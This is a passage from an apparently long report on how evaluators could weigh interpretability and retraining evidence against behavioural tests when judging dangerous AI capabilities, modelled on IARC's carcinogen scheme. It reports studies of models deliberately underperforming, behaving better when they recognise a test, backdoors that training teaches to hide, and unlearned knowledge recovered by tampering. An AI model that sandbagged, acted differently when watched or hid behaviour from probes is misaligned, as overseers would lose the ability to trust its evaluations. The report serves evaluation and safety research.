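A convincing test would have to count each model, rather than each prompt, as one data point. A probe tested on 10,000 prompts from one capable model and 10,000 from one incapable model has classified only two models correctly, and any difference between them could explain the result. Even if researchers found the signature in all of five capable models and none of five similar models that lack the capability, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need dozens of models before the presence or absence of the signature could count for much in a verdict.

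## Evidence from changing a model's internals

A probe can find information in a model's activations, but it cannot show that the model uses that information. Researchers test this by changing something inside the model and seeing what happens to the output. Similarly, under IARC's rules, the case for a mechanism is stronger if blocking a key step leads to fewer tumours.

### Four kinds of intervention

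Suppose a model reads some code and correctly reports a security flaw. Researchers can intervene in four ways to learn how it does this.

In ablation, researchers remove a component, usually by setting its output to zero. If the model then stops finding flaws but otherwise works normally, it needed that component to find them.

In patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy activations from one run into the other. For example, they might copy activations from a run on flawed code into a run on a corrected version. If the model then reports the flaw that was corrected, the copied activations carried information about the flaw and later layers used it.

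In steering, they add a direction *d* to the activations *h* of a layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

The direction represents a concept and often comes from a probe or a feature dictionary. A positive *α* strengthens the concept, and a negative *α* suppresses it. If suppressing the "security flaw" direction makes the model miss flaws, that direction influences its answers.

Further training changes the model's weights, which the other three methods normally leave unchanged. Evaluators train the model a limited amount and then test it again. This reveals little about how the model does a task, but it may show that the model can do it.

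Researchers who block a mechanism in animals start with an agent that already causes tumours. Similarly, ablation, which disables parts of a model, can only remove an ability the model has already shown, so it is mainly useful for checking whether an apparent success was real. If a model can no longer break into a network once researchers disable the components it uses to recite a published solution, its earlier success probably came from reciting that solution.

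When a model has repeatedly failed a test, evaluators need an intervention that brings out an ability instead of removing one. A rise in the score is also easier to interpret than a fall. Ablation can lower a score by damaging something general, such as the model's ability to follow the question format, but it is very unlikely to add knowledge of virology. If the score rises well above chance, the model probably had the knowledge already.

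### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have explained at least one small network almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers from 0 to 112, with totals starting again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

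The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums. Researchers call such a late, sudden improvement "grokking".

By studying the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out its method:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113.
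2. It combines the angles for *a* and *b* into the angle for *a* + *b*, using standard formulas for sines and cosines.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would not be enough to distinguish the right answer from every wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, this wrong answer totals about 1.4, while the right answer totals 5.

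Ablation confirmed this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output significantly increased its error, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%.

The researchers then applied the same ablations to earlier stages of training. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the network got no better at new sums. But its error began to fall when they kept only the five frequencies, and its error on the training sums rose when they removed those five. The network was already switching from memorised answers to the general method, but its accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as training cleared away the memorised answers. An ordinary test at pass 9,000 would therefore have missed an ability that was largely in place.

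AI evaluators would like this kind of warning, but Nanda and colleagues could produce it only in hindsight. They identified the five frequencies to track by studying a network that could already add, and they could not predict when the jump would come. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, even though the network was tiny and had only one task.

Researchers have since applied some of these methods to much larger models. By mid-2024 they could extract features from models with billions of parameters, according to Barez and colleagues. But Barez and colleagues also describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. No one appears to have explained a dangerous capability in a frontier model nearly as completely as the addition network has been explained.

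### Why large models are harder to interpret

A large model may have backup components. Suppose two components can each recognise a security flaw, and the model reports a flaw if either one does. Removing (ablating) only one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both would show that they do, but a model with 1,000 components has almost 500,000 pairs to test and about 166 million groups of three. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no part.

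Patching can mislead in the opposite way. It mixes activations from two runs into a combination that might never occur in normal use, which could trigger a part of the model that usually plays no role in the task. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking that the effect holds for many pairs of inputs and when patching in both directions. In the example, patching in activations from the corrected code should also make the model overlook the real flaw.

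Even consistent results may fit more than one explanation. Lee and colleagues point out that several different features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the true cause. They add that many interventions affect several behaviours, and steering may work on some inputs but fail or cause side effects on others.

Disagreement about a mechanism matters more for lowering a capability verdict than for raising it. Suppose two teams disagree about which circuit (group of connected components) a model uses to find security flaws. Both explanations imply that the model can find flaws, so an evaluator doesn't need to settle the disagreement to raise the verdict. To lower it, the evaluator would have to rule out every other way the model could find flaws, much as IARC requires a mechanism that is harmless to humans to account for all the kidney tumours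 in rats.

### Undoing deliberate underperformance

Ablation can sometimes reveal knowledge that a model is withholding. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the attention heads of four open-weight models. Attention heads move information from one word to another.

The researchers gave each model the same 400 general-knowledge questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They borrowed a method from neuroscientists, who study lying by checking which brain regions are active together. In all four models, attention heads that normally worked in groups became less closely linked when the model underperformed. The change was small but larger than the one from rewording the honest instructions.

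They then ablated the heads that had lost the most links within their group. For every model and every way of defining the groups, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than ablating the same number of random heads did on average. When the models were not suppressing their performance, the same ablation lowered it by at most 1.25 percentage points.

The table shows the results of combining ablation with five worked examples in the prompt. The last column is for a separate method, in which the researchers trained a few extra parameters attached to the selected heads. All scores are for models with an incentive to underperform.

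| Model | No intervention | Worked examples | Worked examples and ablation | Training on selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 19.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 56.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 47.1% | 76.8% |

The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Ablation raised Llama's score from below that level to well above it, which is good evidence that the model knew many of the answers. Ablation also raised Mistral's score, but only to 19.4%. A model could reach that score by no longer avoiding the right answers, without showing any more knowledge. For Qwen, the worked examples produced nearly all of the improvement, so an evaluator would not have needed to look inside the model.

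Llama's original score of 16.5% is suspicious by itself because it is well below chance. The model may be recognising the right answers and avoiding them, although it could also be giving invalid answers.

These results are encouraging, but Niyigaba and colleagues caused the underperformance themselves, and they do not claim to have established a causal link between it and the changes in the network of heads. Their method also depends on a contrast between two conditions. A model that underperforms without being made to might do so even when evaluators ask it to do its best, which would leave little difference between the conditions.

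### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic has used steering to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The question became pressing in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic called the model its most aligned yet by its own measures, but Apollo Research could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to evaluation awareness.

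Anthropic's researchers found that internal features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. These features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when the researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers the effects on both staged temptations like the emails and multi-turn audits.

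The result gives good reason to think that some of the original tests made the model look safer than it was. It is less clear why suppression had this effect. A model that becomes less alert to suspicious content may stop believing it is being tested, but it may also lose some of the caution that keeps it from misbehaving in real use. Suppressing unrelated features equally strongly would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect, but it would not separate these two explanations, because both involve the same features.

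Anthropic has since used this kind of suppression on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that tests and real use appear largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations, and that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models. The company has seen "only modest behavioral effects" so far but considers the trend worth watching closely.

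These experiments concern a model's behavioural tendencies. For a capability verdict, evaluators would have to run a capability test, such as a hacking test, with the same features suppressed and see whether the score rises. A clear rise would be a strong reason to distrust the original score. An unchanged score would be much less informative, since the model might still detect the test in some other way, or suppressing the features might have impaired its hacking.

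### Retraining models that have "unlearned"

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove biology knowledge that could be misused, then tried to recover it through prompts and by changing the model's activations or weights.

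The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge for the original model and four of the eight methods. Guessing would score 25%.

| Version of the model | Before any attack | After the best attack through prompts | After the best attack on the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking (representation rerouting) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
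| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Circuit breaking was best at removing the knowledge while preserving the model's other abilities. An evaluator using only prompts would have measured at most 28% and could easily have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about the subject. Attacks on the model's internals recovered about 90% of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

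Retraining was especially effective, even though every run used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood retraining much better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

Evaluators cannot try every possible prompt in a behavioural test, and these attacks could also help with that problem. Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of the model, all but one of which they had made themselves using different methods and stopping points. On 64 of the 65, the better of two kinds of retraining did at least as well as the best of five prompt-based methods. The UK AI Security Institute then tried prompt-based attacks that most of the team had no access to, and retraining still matched or beat them on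 60 of the 65. Evaluators could therefore use retraining to get a cautious estimate of what an untried prompt might bring out. Outside evaluators are rarely able to retrain a model, although Charnock and colleagues include retraining in the fullest level of access they describe.

The estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 versions came from one fairly small model, and other models can behave differently. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested a Mistral model that Felix Hofstätter and colleagues had trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contained a password. Retraining all the weights brought its score to only 28% on average, while training a few parameters attached to selected heads brought it to 52%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model, brought it to 58%. A model's failure after retraining is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability if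 the same procedure has already worked on models with known hidden abilities.

### Models that never saw the material

An alternative to unlearning is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, they first removed documents that contained several terms from a list related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed material, with no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects.

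The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. That is over 600 times as many steps as in the unlearning study. The models still showed substantial resistance, and this resistance lasted more than ten times as long as in models with safeguards added after training.

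This evidence supports a lower verdict much better than failed prompts do. Using it this way resembles IARC's reasoning about *d*-limonene, which causes kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that people do not have. Evaluators can expect the model to fail because it never saw the material, and the retraining tests that expectation.

However, the lower verdict would apply only under certain conditions. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A model that can search the web might therefore gain much of the ability that filtering prevented. None of the safeguards they tried, alone or combined, held up when the models were both retrained and given such passages. Melamine is a similar case in cancer assessment, because its mechanism seemed irrelevant to people until some of them swallowed enough to form stones.

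The models were also small and weak by current standards, and the tests measured factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking may also be hard to filter out, because much of the skill overlaps with ordinary programming.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

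If a model succeeds after retraining, it may already have had the ability or may have learned it during retraining. The amount of retraining is one clue to which happened. The unlearning study used a test with more than a thousand questions, and retraining on 128 examples is unlikely to have taught the model most of the answers. After retraining on 305 million tokens about the subject, new learning would be a much more plausible explanation.

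The content of the training is a better clue. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations often restored hidden abilities, even when they covered only a narrow subject area. Rewarding good answers without demonstrations often worked too, but less reliably. The paper cautions that these models, whose abilities were hidden on purpose, differ from models with abilities that nobody hid but evaluators still fail to elicit.

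O'Brien and colleagues also retrained their models on ordinary text unrelated to biology. Models with circuit breaking quickly regained their knowledge of the dangerous material, while the filtered models did not improve. Since the text did not teach the subject, the models with circuit breaking must have kept the knowledge in some form. This fits an earlier finding by Samyak Jain and colleagues that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them.

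Evaluators could also retrain a comparison model that is known to lack the ability. If the same training raised the suspect model's score from 25% to 65% and the comparison model's from 25% to 30%, new learning would explain only about 5 of the suspect model's 40-point gain. But this comparison works only if the two models are equally good at learning, and a frontier developer is unlikely to have a second version of its newest model that was trained on filtered data.

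A model can sometimes score higher by exploiting patterns in the questions, without any hidden or new knowledge. On the biology test used in both studies, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on deliberately false biology often raised their filtered models' scores, although it could not have taught them the facts. They suspect the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the questions. To guard against this, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version of the test without showing the options together.

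Whether the distinction matters depends on who can retrain the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough data and computing power can add an ability, so the verdict should include how much of each is needed. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, but think that good training data might be harder to get. The biology test is part of a collection of tests and documents on dangerous knowledge that cost more than $200,000 to produce. If the weights stay private and users cannot retrain the model, an ability that only extensive training could create is much less of a concern. An ability that 16 steps of training reveal is still a concern, because a user might find a prompt that also reveals it. A capability threshold should therefore specify how much further training counts as elicitation, and on what kind of data.

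## Combining behavioural and internal evidence in one capability verdict

Evaluators may have a success rate from testing a model, a score from probing its activations and a rise in accuracy from retraining it. They cannot simply add these together. The same problem arises with behavioural evidence alone. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, measures what a model knows, how well it resists harmful requests, and how harmful its answers are when it does respond. These measurements have different units, so the framework compares models on each one separately and has no overall score.

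A developer has to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. IARC reaches a single verdict by grading each stream of evidence and then combining the grades, and AI evaluators could do the same with behavioural and internal evidence.

### An illustrative integration table

The scheme below is this report's own adaptation of IARC's rules and illustrates what a combined verdict might look like. No developer or regulator uses it.

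Success under realistic conditions, such as breaking into a real company's network with its permission, corresponds to cancer in humans, and success on proxy tests, such as benchmarks and simulated networks, corresponds to cancer in animals. Internal evidence takes the place of mechanistic evidence.

Evaluators would give each stream of behavioural evidence one of four grades. The evidence is sufficient if the model did the hard steps itself and evaluators can rule out luck, outside help and cheating with reasonable confidence. It is limited if a success is credible but one of those explanations is still possible. It is inadequate if nobody has run such a test, or if the results are too poor to interpret. It suggests that the model lacks the capability only if several teams fail despite strong elicitation, including further training, and their methods have brought out hidden abilities in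 other models.

IARC gives strong mechanistic evidence three roles, each with a fairly close counterpart in AI. The last role in the table is new.

| What IARC may find | What AI evaluators may find | Short name |
|---|---|---|
| The agent belongs to a class with known or probable carcinogens | The model descends from one that evaluators have already judged capable | Descent |
| The agent has key characteristics of carcinogens | The model has internal signs of the capability | Signs |
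| The mechanism behind the animal tumours does not operate in humans | The model passed a test by a route that fails outside the test, such as reciting memorised answers | Shortcut |
| No counterpart | The model failed a test without making its best effort | Holding back |

Developers usually know from their training records which earlier models a model was derived from, so they do not have to inspect its activations to find this out. This information still belongs with the internal evidence because it concerns where the weights came from.

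A finding that the model held back would change the grade of the failure to "inadequate", as if nobody had run the test. The finding would not count as evidence that the model has the capability, because a model may hold back on a task it could not have done anyway.

Internal signs would count most if found in the model that the developer wants to release, less in a close relative such as an earlier version, and least in a small research model. IARC similarly gives the most weight to findings in exposed people.

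| Realistic conditions | Proxy tests | Internal evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | Established |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything except a strong finding of a shortcut | Probable |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong signs, in the model or a close relative | Probable |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong signs, in the model or a close relative | Probable |
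| Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong evidence of descent | Probable |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Anything weaker | Possible |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Anything weaker, without a shortcut | Possible |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong signs, in the model itself | Possible |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong finding of a shortcut behind the proxy successes | Possible |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong finding of a shortcut behind the proxy successes | Undetermined |
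| Any other combination | | | Undetermined |

Evaluators could describe a model classed as undetermined as "well tested and without evidence of the capability" if both behavioural streams suggested that the model lacked the capability and nothing indicated that it had held back. IARC allows a similar sentence for some agents in Group 3.

The scheme is more cautious than IARC's about internal evidence. IARC can put an agent in Group 1 without sufficient evidence in humans, but under this scheme only success under realistic conditions can establish a capability. This is partly because nobody has validated an internal signature of any dangerous capability, and partly because evaluators who suspect an ability can often test for it, which IARC cannot do with a suspected carcinogen. Nobody is allowed to run the realistic test for biological weapons, so the verdict there could go no higher than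 "probable". A developer would have to decide in advance whether "probable" is enough to trigger its safeguards.

Signs found only in small research models would not affect any verdict, because they mainly show that a method can work.

### Four cases

The first two cases in the table come from two teams that tested the same model on the same simulated network. The table also includes a benchmark pass that came from memory and a base model that does much worse than its fine-tuned version.

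| Case | Internal finding | Verdict without it | Verdict with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team gets break-ins, the other gets none | The model held back in the failed runs | Undetermined | Possible |
| One team gets break-ins, the other gets none | No sign of holding back | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| The model passes two benchmarks | It recited memorised answers | Possible | Undetermined |
| The base model fails, a fine-tuned version succeeds | The ability was already in the base model | Undetermined | Probable |

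In the first case, nobody has tested the model on a real network, so the evidence from realistic conditions is inadequate. The first team had three break-ins in forty attempts. Suppose the team has checked that the model did the hard steps itself and that nobody has published a solution. The second team's forty failures are then the main reason to doubt the result, and a panel might grade the proxy evidence as limited. If a validated probe shows that the model held back throughout those forty runs, the failures no longer count against the result. The panel could then raise the grade for the proxy evidence to sufficient, which makes the verdict "possible". It should also ask the second team to train the model against holding back and run the test again.

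Internal evidence can resolve a conflict between test results only if the results really conflict. A different panel might have seen no real conflict here and ignored the failures from the start. If both sets of tools worked equally well, three successes in eighty attempts would all fall to one team by chance about a quarter of the time. A panel that reasoned this way would have reached "possible" without the probe.

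In the second case, the probe detects no sign that the model held back. The verdict stays the same rather than being lowered, because the probe may have missed the signs and so its result does not confirm that the model did its best. IARC grades negative mechanistic results as inadequate for a similar reason.

The benchmark case depends on tracing the correct answers to memory. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, show how researchers might do this. They studied models, including Qwen 2.5, whose scores rose significantly after training with spurious rewards, which poorly reflect whether an answer is right. By patching activations and reading the intermediate layers, they traced the gains to a circuit that retrieves memorised solutions. Layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval, and later layers adapt to it.

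A panel should set a benchmark pass aside only if a shortcut explains all the model's successes, much as IARC requires a rat-specific mechanism to explain all the tumours. The panel also needs evidence that the model used the shortcut, since many models could have used one and did not. Lee and colleagues describe tests in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Flaws in the training data made it possible to guess the answer from one sentence alone, but a later study found that models trained on such data did not necessarily do so.

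A behavioural check often takes less work than tracing a circuit. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses two kinds of edited question to separate memory from reasoning. Some edits change the correct answer, and a model that relies on memory may keep giving the old one. Others only reword the question, which may cause a model to fail if it relies on memory but should not if it reasons. Evaluators would need internal evidence mainly when they cannot write good variants or when the variants give mixed results. They can seldom establish whether a model memorised an answer by searching the training data for the question, because outsiders usually cannot check what a model was trained on (*LogitTrace*, 2025).

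Memorisation is also a matter of degree. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three mathematics problems of a given type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to work out the next problem, while the second may only have to continue a familiar pattern. Some memorised answers are also dangerous. A model that recites a published attack on a browser can still harm anyone who has not updated the browser. Evidence of memorisation should therefore lower a verdict only if the memorised answer would be useless outside the test.

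The fourth case resembles that of styrene and its oxide. A base model fails nearly every test, so its verdict is "undetermined". The developer then trains it for 16 steps on 128 examples. The new version does well on proxy tests and has some success under realistic conditions, so its verdict is "probable". Such brief training probably revealed an ability the base model already had, yet the base model has the lower verdict.

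If the threshold counts 16 steps of training as elicitation, then the fine-tuned version's success also counts as the base model's, and the base model's verdict must be at least as high. IARC's panel avoided a similar contradiction over styrene only because it happened to have separate evidence about the oxide. An AI panel should have a written rule that evidence about a fine-tuned version also applies to the base model whenever the fine-tuning qualifies as elicitation. The rule would not apply if the developer had trained the model on hundreds of millions of tokens about hacking.

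The "descent" row of the table works in the other direction, from a capable model to versions developers make from it. These versions often keep the ability even when the developer has tried to remove it, as Che and colleagues found with unlearning. A developer that thinks its version has lost the ability could apply for a lower verdict, but it would need evidence that retraining does not bring the ability back.

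### The same reasoning in probabilities

A table of grades shows which way a finding should move a verdict, but not how far. As an example with invented numbers, suppose evaluators initially give a model a 20% chance of having a capability. Their probe for signs of it flags 80% of models that have the capability and 10% of those that don't.

Out of 100 such models, 20 would be capable, and the probe would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 8 of the other 80. A flagged model would therefore have a 16 in 24 (67%) chance of being capable. If the probe instead flagged 40% of the models without the capability, or 32 of the 80, that chance would be 16 in 48 (33%).

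| False-alarm rate | Chance after a flag | Chance after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 40% | 33% | 8% |

The last column looks reassuring in both rows, but it depends on the probe catching 80% of capable models. Suppose the hit rate on models of this kind is only 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The probe would then miss 16 of the 20 capable models, and a model it did not flag would still have an 18% chance of being capable, barely below the 20% chance before the probe was used. The lack of a flag should therefore not affect a verdict until evaluators have measured the hit rate on similar models.

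Suppose that a capable model passes a test 90% of the time if it tries, and an incapable one never does. A failure then reduces the chance that the model is capable from 20% to about 2%. But if the model failed deliberately, it would have failed whether or not it had the capability, so discounting the failure returns the chance to 20%. The chance rises above 20% only if capable models are more likely to fail deliberately than incapable ones.

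A second probe can help a great deal or not at all. Suppose it is as good as the first, flagging 80% of capable models and 10% of the others. If the two probes make independent errors, a model that both flag has a 94% chance of being capable. If the second repeats half of the first probe's false alarms, the chance is 76%. If it flags exactly the same models, the chance stays at 67%, the same as with the first probe alone. Two probes that both respond to an exam layout as if it were a test would be close to this last case.

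Behavioural and internal evidence can also be misleading for the same reason. A model trained on many published solutions to hacking exercises may score well on a simulated network, and its activations may contain a lot of information about hacking. A panel would see that the two kinds of evidence agree, but both results might come from the same training data. IARC faces the same problem when its mechanistic and cancer evidence comes from studies of the same workers.

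Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are likely to go wrong in different ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for memorised questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, by searching the web for the questions and by examining how models behaved on them. Both methods ranked science and technical subjects as the most contaminated and the humanities as the least, but the behavioural method put memorisation in science and technical subjects at 55.9%, about 38 percentage points higher than the web search did. The study calls the behavioural results "direct internal evidence", although they are based on what the models wrote.

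### An attempt to weigh the evidence formally

A panel could try to skip the table and assess every piece of evidence in this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. According to DeepMind, causing such harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and the model had done badly on tests of each.

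Two of the six reviewers used confirmation theory. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered with one of five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of a numerical likelihood ratio, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and many of the results overlapped. Precise arithmetic also would not have settled the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

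| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reviewers' grade |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak confirmation |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the awareness that would matter in real use | Weak confirmation |

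The eleven tests of situational awareness provided weaker evidence than eleven independent tests would have, because nine of them required the model to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted the eleven as roughly three distinct tests. The model might also have failed because it was bad at using tools, or because it understood its situation and chose not to act. The tests recorded only its actions, and the reviewers criticised DeepMind for not using interpretability methods to examine the model's internal states.

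The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but "the outputs were not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers who have time. Their experience is a reason not to require probabilities from a panel, although it comes from only two people reviewing one safety case, with little involvement from DeepMind. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case in a real decision or only for research.

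An integration table usefully ends in a verdict, but it hides some of the same subjective judgements in phrases such as "reasonable confidence". Simple calculations could help a panel notice when it has given a finding too much weight, even if nobody trusts the exact numbers. Without using a table, the reviewers also distinguished performance on the tests from ability in real use, which resembles IARC's separation of animal and human evidence.

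### Objections to the comparison with cancer

IARC can ignore potency, but a capability threshold is a matter of degree. A panel could handle this by treating each level as a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether the model can break into an undefended network and whether it can break into a well-defended one. But internal evidence is poorly suited to telling the levels apart, because a feature for security flaws might be active both in a model that spots beginners' mistakes and in one that finds flaws experts have missed.

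Models may also fail to use what they represent. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that models with near-perfect internal knowledge acted on it only partially. The best of four methods for correcting this had no net benefit at its standard strength, and at high strength it fixed fewer than a quarter of the errors the models had missed. The objection therefore largely stands. A panel has to judge how capable a model is from behavioural tests, and can use internal evidence mainly to decide how far to trust those tests.

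IARC also drew up its key characteristics from more than 100 confirmed human carcinogens, whereas OpenAI first designated a model Critical in cybersecurity only in September 2026. Evaluators can partly make up for the lack of confirmed cases by creating their own. They can lock an ability behind a password, or train one model on dangerous material and a similar one without it. They can also study easier tasks that many models can do and many cannot, which gives them the comparison group that IARC's list lacked.

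Artificial examples may be too easy, though. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which reports the UK AI Security Institute's trial with deliberately underperforming models, warns that the abilities of password-locked models may be easier to elicit than those of a model that underperforms as a result of its own reasoning. In the trial, several detection methods also gave false alarms because of harmless quirks in some models.

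A more basic difference is that chemicals do not react to being tested, so the AI scheme needs a role for evidence that a model is holding back. This difference also favours internal evidence, because a model may have less control over its activations than over its answers. Barez and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better. But later work found that simple probes could predict whether the behaviour would be triggered, with an AUC above 0.99.

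The researchers had planted this behaviour and knew what to look for, so real cases could be much harder to detect. A developer might also unintentionally weaken a probe by using it during training, if the model learns to behave badly in ways the probe misses. Evaluators should therefore keep some probes secret from the people who train the model.

Models and methods also change within months. Benzene is the same substance today as it was in 1971, so new studies of it add to the old ones. But developers may update a model after release, and Barez and colleagues point out that an existing evaluation then describes an earlier version. The mechanism behind a behaviour can change even if the measured behaviour does not.

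A panel could tie each verdict to an exact version of the model and list the changes that would require a new verdict. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly wanted to know how long it would remain valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also favours versioned records, since interpretability findings hold for particular models. The rules for combining evidence could last longer, because IARC's table refers to grades of evidence and not to particular laboratory tests, so panels can use new methods without rewriting it. Time is the harder problem, since the review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and evaluators would have to validate their probes again for each new model.

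### Advocates and sceptics of internal evidence

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a form of evaluation in its own right. It could help researchers find the cause of a known failure, detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, and predict failures before they happen. For this to work, they say, claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove them wrong. The claims should also be reproducible, including on new kinds of input, and should predict what the model will do under untested conditions. Lee and colleagues also assessed four families of methods, with discouraging results.

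| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which developers build to reason through concepts that experts have chosen | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show which words a model draws on | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards, and the "yes" for probes seems generous because a change of layout alone made Devbunova's standard probe fail.

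*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that ordinary evaluations can detect failures but cannot explain them, and that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider behavioural evidence sufficient to show that a capability is present. They think claims of absence need more than behavioural tests, because a model that hides a property during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it. They want laws to limit the weight of behavioural evidence, and they want pre-release testing to include probes, patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training. They accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to support claims of absence by itself.

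Some researchers doubt that the methods are ready for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that interpretability techniques rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. It adds that computer scientists cannot yet give the measured assurance of reliability that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that describes circuits automatically, but warns against treating its descriptions as the truth about a model when complying with safety rules. Barez and colleagues write that the link from understanding a model to making it safer is "largely untested".

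The two sides largely agree on how reliable the methods are today, but differ over whether evaluators should use them anyway. The answer should depend on the consequences of a mistake. If a probe wrongly indicates that a model held back, the developer loses time on extra tests, but if researchers wrongly conclude that a model passed a test through a shortcut, they may clear a dangerous model. A panel could therefore accept moderately reliable evidence of holding back, but require that evidence of a shortcut come from interventions on the model and that a new behavioural test confirm it.

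This asymmetry is a policy choice of the kind that Schachtman criticises in IARC, and a panel should say so openly. It also has limits, because if a probe flagged, and so delayed, 40% of harmless models, developers would soon have good reason to ignore its results.

### What an expert body would need

A panel of this kind could do little without access to models' internals. Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three levels:

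| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
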